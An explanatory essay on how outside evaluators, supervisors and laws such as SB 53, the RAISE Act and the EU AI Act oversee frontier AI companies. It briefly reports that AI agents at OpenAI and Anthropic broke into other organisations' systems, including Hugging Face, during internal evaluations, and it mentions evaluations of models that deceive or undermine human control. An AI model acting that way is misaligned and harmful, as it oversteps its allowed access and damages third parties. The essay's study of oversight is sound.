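Outsiders have often tested a model only shortly before its release. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that this is too late, because a dangerous model could do harm inside the company long before any customer uses it. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during internal evaluations, so no test of a finished product could have prevented the attack. Much of the risk also depends on the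 company's own procedures, such as whether it monitors all its agents.

### Evaluators inside the companies

An *embedded evaluator* is an outside assessor who has nearly the same access to a company's systems and information as an employee. In September 2026 Amodei and Altman each promised to let such evaluators into their companies. A team from METR had started work at Anthropic by mid-October, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

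| Evaluator | What it examines | Access | Limits on what it publishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Models' risks, incidents and safety practices | Six staff, with tools close to those of Anthropic's own risk team | Anthropic can require redactions in preset categories |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to undermine human control, and whether anyone would notice | Six staff for four months, with selected models, records and researchers | OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information |
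| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in one very large training run | Versions of the model, records of its behaviour and monitoring data from that run | OpenAI's general rules for assessors |
| Transluce at OpenAI | How well OpenAI's tests detect deception and manipulation | Six weeks with a handful of models, including at least one unreleased model | Redactions, and no results on models used only inside OpenAI |
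| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside a model during training | Researchers work with OpenAI on the model's internal workings | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some lessons |

None of the published terms gives an evaluator stop authority. They can warn the company and, within limits, the public.

METR's access at Anthropic is the widest. Its staff there have company laptops and desks, and Anthropic encourages employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues, according to the Ukrainian news article *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). Anthropic compared the arrangement to regulators placing resident examiners in the largest banks.

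OpenAI's assessors have narrower access. Transluce writes in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. It can ask to see more, but OpenAI decides whether to allow it. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, complained that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo Research, Apollo must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance.

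OpenAI told NPR that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that the company expects to deepen the relationships over time. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but thought the programme fell short of Altman's promise.

Informal conversations matter because a company may not know which documents are important. In May 2026, OpenAI's engineers noticed unauthorised traffic. An evaluator might have found nothing about it in the files that OpenAI had selected, but might have heard about it over lunch with the engineers and asked what it was.

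OpenAI's arrangement has one clear advantage for directors. Transluce will give its complete, unredacted findings to the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee and can raise concerns with it directly. Transluce has no authority to halt a release, but the committee does, and Transluce can do technical work that the committee's part-time directors, who have no known staff, cannot. A six-week pilot is too short to show how well this works.

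### What the public gets to read

Shareholders benefit from an evaluator's judgement only if they can read it. Anthropic cannot veto reports by the evaluator METR, but it can require METR to remove customer data, privileged legal advice and details of how Anthropic's models are built, among other things. METR may describe the redactions in general terms and say whether it thinks they were justified.

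Those terms are stricter on Anthropic than the ones for METR's November assessment of how much AI was speeding up research. For that study, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it redacted a lot. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose whether they depended on the redacted material. Future reports may contain more evidence, although much of what investors want to know could fall under the exception for model design.

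An unusual restriction, quoted by Mowshowitz, prevents Apollo Research from publishing information from OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer says that a manager ignored a warning, and OpenAI declines to confirm this. Apollo Research could report that OpenAI had declined and explain how that limited its conclusions, but readers would not learn what the engineer had said. A cautious investor might still treat the refusal as a bad sign.

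OpenAI cannot ask Apollo Research to redact a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) also stresses the evaluator's right to explain the conditions and limits of its work, which should make it harder for OpenAI to present a narrow assessment as a general endorsement.

Companies have good reasons for some secrecy. METR disclosed two security incidents of its own in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to publicly available models, and later searched METR's public systems for weaknesses. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but an evaluator that knew several companies' secrets would be a more valuable target. Companies can reduce this risk by giving evaluators broad access to information while limiting what they can take away. OpenAI, for example, is providing Transluce with on-site devices.

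### Who pays, and who is qualified?

METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, though companies give it free access to their models. It can afford this because donors and other funders support it. By August 2026, it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. Transluce is also unpaid for its pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs.

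Anthropic pays another of its evaluators, the consulting firm Accenture. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reported that Anthropic itself said pooled or government funding would be better. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). The money could train many more evaluators, but a paid evaluator has a reason not to upset its client. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite the energy company Enron, which paid the accounting firm Arthur Andersen millions of dollars. Andersen approved Enron's accounts, and both firms collapsed.

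Unpaid evaluators can also be too close to the company they assess. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is not truly independent and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks the independence rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR from auditing Anthropic.

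METR's record is better than this criticism implies, since it has publicly contradicted Anthropic's account of how close the company was to its own warning threshold. But Anthropic could end METR's access, and would have the most reason to do so when METR found something alarming. Publishing the reason for any early termination would make such a decision more embarrassing, but wouldn't restore METR's access.

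Stricter independence rules would also worsen the shortage of qualified people, because many of those who can test a frontier model have worked for a company that makes one. OpenAI's protocols include cooling-off periods and disclosures of conflicts of interest, which limit such conflicts without excluding everyone with relevant experience. Goodfire's case shows how hard it can be to decide who counts as independent. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. He thought Goodfire's role looked a lot like contract work.

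Outsiders also need tests that others can repeat. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). If two groups get different results from the same test, directors at least know the answer is uncertain.

### A supervisor who can say no

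An evaluator who finds a serious problem may be unable to stop the company from going ahead. In *Who Can Say No?* (October 2026), Rosenbacke and colleagues wrote that, as far as they could see, no AI company had named anyone outside the company who could stop anything. They proposed three changes.

#### A name on each decision

Before a company releases a model, expands its training or lets agents run, it would record who supplied the evidence, who objected, who decided, and whether anyone could still reverse the decision. It would later add what happened after the decision. The public would see a summary naming the decision-maker. The supervisor would keep the evidence and the objectors' names, so that a junior engineer could object without fear of punishment.

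The record would cover choices made long before a release. For example, when OpenAI's staff advised against stopping a suspicious evaluation in June 2026, a record would have shown who accepted that advice and what they knew. Each AI agent would also have a named owner, a stated purpose and an expiry date, and the agent would stop after that date unless someone renewed it.

Holding people personally responsible can make them choose whatever is easiest to defend, just as a surgeon can keep her death rate low by refusing the sickest patients. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore want reviewers to judge how someone made a decision rather than how it turned out. That would help, but an executive who expects to be named in the newspapers may not trust the reviewers to be fair.

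#### Power to stop

The second proposal would turn embedded evaluators into supervisors. All participating companies would pay into a fund that an independent body managed, so no company would pay its own supervisor. A concern would go first to a senior manager, then to the company's board, and then to the independent body, with a deadline at each stage. Someone who did not report to the chief executive could finally stop any of three things:

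- a training run that uses more than a set amount of computing power;
- the release of a model above a set level of capability;
- the use of autonomous agents outside a closed test environment.

Bank supervisors have a similar range of powers, from sending a critical letter to withdrawing a licence, and mostly use the mild ones. Banks take the letters seriously because stronger measures could follow. But before Credit Suisse collapsed over a weekend in 2023, the Swiss regulator, FINMA, had worried about the bank for years and used many of its powers, though never the strongest.

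An AI supervisor could be just as hesitant. Stopping the leading company's best model might wipe out billions of dollars of savings and please its rivals, while the danger might still be uncertain. Rosenbacke and colleagues would require the supervisor to record its decisions not to act so that others could review them, which would at least make it harder to do nothing without a reason.

#### Time to build and time to check

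Companies would also publish how long each new generation of models took to build and how long an independent team needed to complete a review whose contents the team had set in advance.

Suppose a company finishes a new model every 90 days, but its only review team needs 120 days to check each one. The team finishes reviewing the first model 120 days after that model is ready, the second 150 days after it is ready, and the fourth 210 days after. By the time the fourth review ends, the company has built two more models. Hiring a second team would solve the problem if there were enough reviewers and the teams could divide the work.

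Rosenbacke and colleagues call this kind of unfinished work *review debt*. They acknowledge that a long review can be poor and a short one excellent, and that companies might manipulate the dates. They therefore propose that each company publish a list of checks to complete before its next major step. Anthropic instead waits 14 days before using a new model to help improve the next one. This is simpler, but the wait could end before anyone has finished checking the model.

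#### From promise to law

A company could almost immediately publish its decision records, its review times and the names of the people with stop authority. Investors would learn a lot from this, and outsiders would gain no new power. Giving a supervisor stop authority would require a contract. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that the contract should take effect only once a certain number of companies have signed, so that the first to sign does not fall behind.

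Starting with an agreement has a precedent. Before the United States had a central bank, New York's banks ran a clearing house that examined its members when rumours spread and expelled those that failed. But an AI company might leave the agreement or move its work abroad if stopping could mean losing years of work, and the agreement would not affect a company that never signed. Investors, insurers and cloud providers could make supervision a condition of doing business, though some of them would also profit from the model.

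The proposal also leaves important rules for later, including how much evidence a stop requires, how long it lasts and how a company can appeal. These rules would determine how often the supervisor blocked safe models. The proposal's basic idea is sound, because authority that a company can cancel is weakest when the company disagrees with the supervisor, which is when it is needed. Lasting authority to order a stop therefore probably needs a law.

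### What the laws require

US state laws mostly require companies to disclose information. The European Union can also restrict a model, and a draft US federal bill would go further.

| Law | Status in early December 2026 | Does it inform owners? | Does it bind managers? | Does it give outsiders a veto? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Yes, through published safety frameworks | Yes, mainly to the company's own framework | No |
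| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Yes, in a similar way | Yes, including a 72-hour deadline for reporting serious incidents | No |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027, with audits from 2028 | Yes, with an independent check | Yes, including annual audits | No |
| EU AI Act | Enforcement powers over general-purpose models since August 2026 | Partly, since much of the information goes to regulators | Yes, including duties to assess and reduce serious risks | Yes, over models on the EU market |
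| SAFE AI Act | Federal discussion draft | Indirectly at best | Yes, through liability and possible limits on development | Yes, for the government |

#### State laws

California's law requires large developers to write a safety framework, publish it and follow it. OpenAI uses its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet this requirement and European ones. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and sooner if lives are in immediate danger. They must also give employees an anonymous way to report serious dangers, and must share those reports with directors at least every quarter. This last rule could help a board learn about a problem that executives would prefer to keep quiet, even if no director could have found it alone.

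The weakness is that companies write the frameworks themselves. A company can obey the law by setting a low standard and meeting it, and it can lower that standard later if it publishes its reasons. Shareholders can compare frameworks, but they still need someone to tell them whether the tests are any good.

New York's law covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers. At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic takes in $1 million of revenue in less than eight minutes, so such a fine would matter mainly as evidence to investors, customers and courts that the company had broken the law.

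Illinois will be the first state to require annual independent audits, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor could give a pension fund a professional opinion on whether executives keep their promises, which the fund can rarely get from the company. But an annual external audit, like an internal one, could miss several models in a row. The law will also create demand for auditors who understand frontier models, but there are few of them and the companies can pay them more.

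#### The European Union

The European Commission can demand documents about a general-purpose model and test it, using its own staff or independent experts. It can also require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Since August 2026, according to The Next Web, it has been able to fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If Anthropic kept up its third-quarter revenue for a year, the maximum fine would be about $2 billion.

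Of the powers now in force, these come closest to a public veto, but they apply most clearly when a company puts a model on the European market. OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents broke into other organisations' systems during tests. The Next Web reported that some lawyers think the act exempts such testing as research. If those lawyers are right, the Commission can first intervene at about the point that Apollo Research considers too late.

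#### The federal draft

The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also let the government block dangerous models and require limits on how fast capabilities grow, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Developers would be liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, which would give shareholders a financial reason to ask about them.

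Unlike METR, these evaluators could stay without the company's permission, and the government behind them could order the company to stop. They would be much more like bank examiners than any current embedded team is. They would also face the same shortage of experts and might hesitate, as FINMA did. Most of the measures would not start for 18 months, and several major releases could happen in that time. The draft would leave stronger state laws in place, but it had only one Republican backer in early December.

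### Private standards under public supervision

Governments may struggle to hire experts and update technical rules quickly enough. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposed that the government authorise private bodies to set standards and certify developers. Developers could choose whether to join, and those certified would get protection from *tort liability*, the duty to compensate people for harm, when customers misused their models.

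Ball would regulate the company as a whole instead of each model, because developers update models constantly and today's most advanced model soon becomes ordinary. A certifier could therefore examine the company's research practices and the models it uses only internally. Several certifiers would compete, so they could try different methods. Companies could also share safety information through the certifiers when competition law might stop them from exchanging it directly.

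Owners would know from a certificate that a specialist had checked the company, and certified managers would have to meet the standard to keep their legal protection. But a certifier could not stop a release if the company was willing to lose that protection. Suppose a certifier demanded a six-week trial that would cost the company $600 million in profit, and the company expected the protection to save it $400 million. The company would do better financially to give up the certificate and release the model.

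The protection could also make owners less careful, since they would pay less when a customer used a model to hurt someone. It would be worthwhile only if certification prevented more harm than the threat of lawsuits did. The SAFE AI Act's liability rule covers a model's own unintended actions, so a law could in principle combine it with Ball's protection against claims over customers' misuse.

Competition between certifiers creates another danger, because a company could choose the most lenient one. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies were paid by the banks that sold mortgage investments, and they gave high ratings to many bad ones. Ball's proposal includes safeguards against certifiers lowering their standards to win business, and would have the government oversee them. Officials would still need enough technical knowledge to recognise a certifier whose tests were too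 easy.
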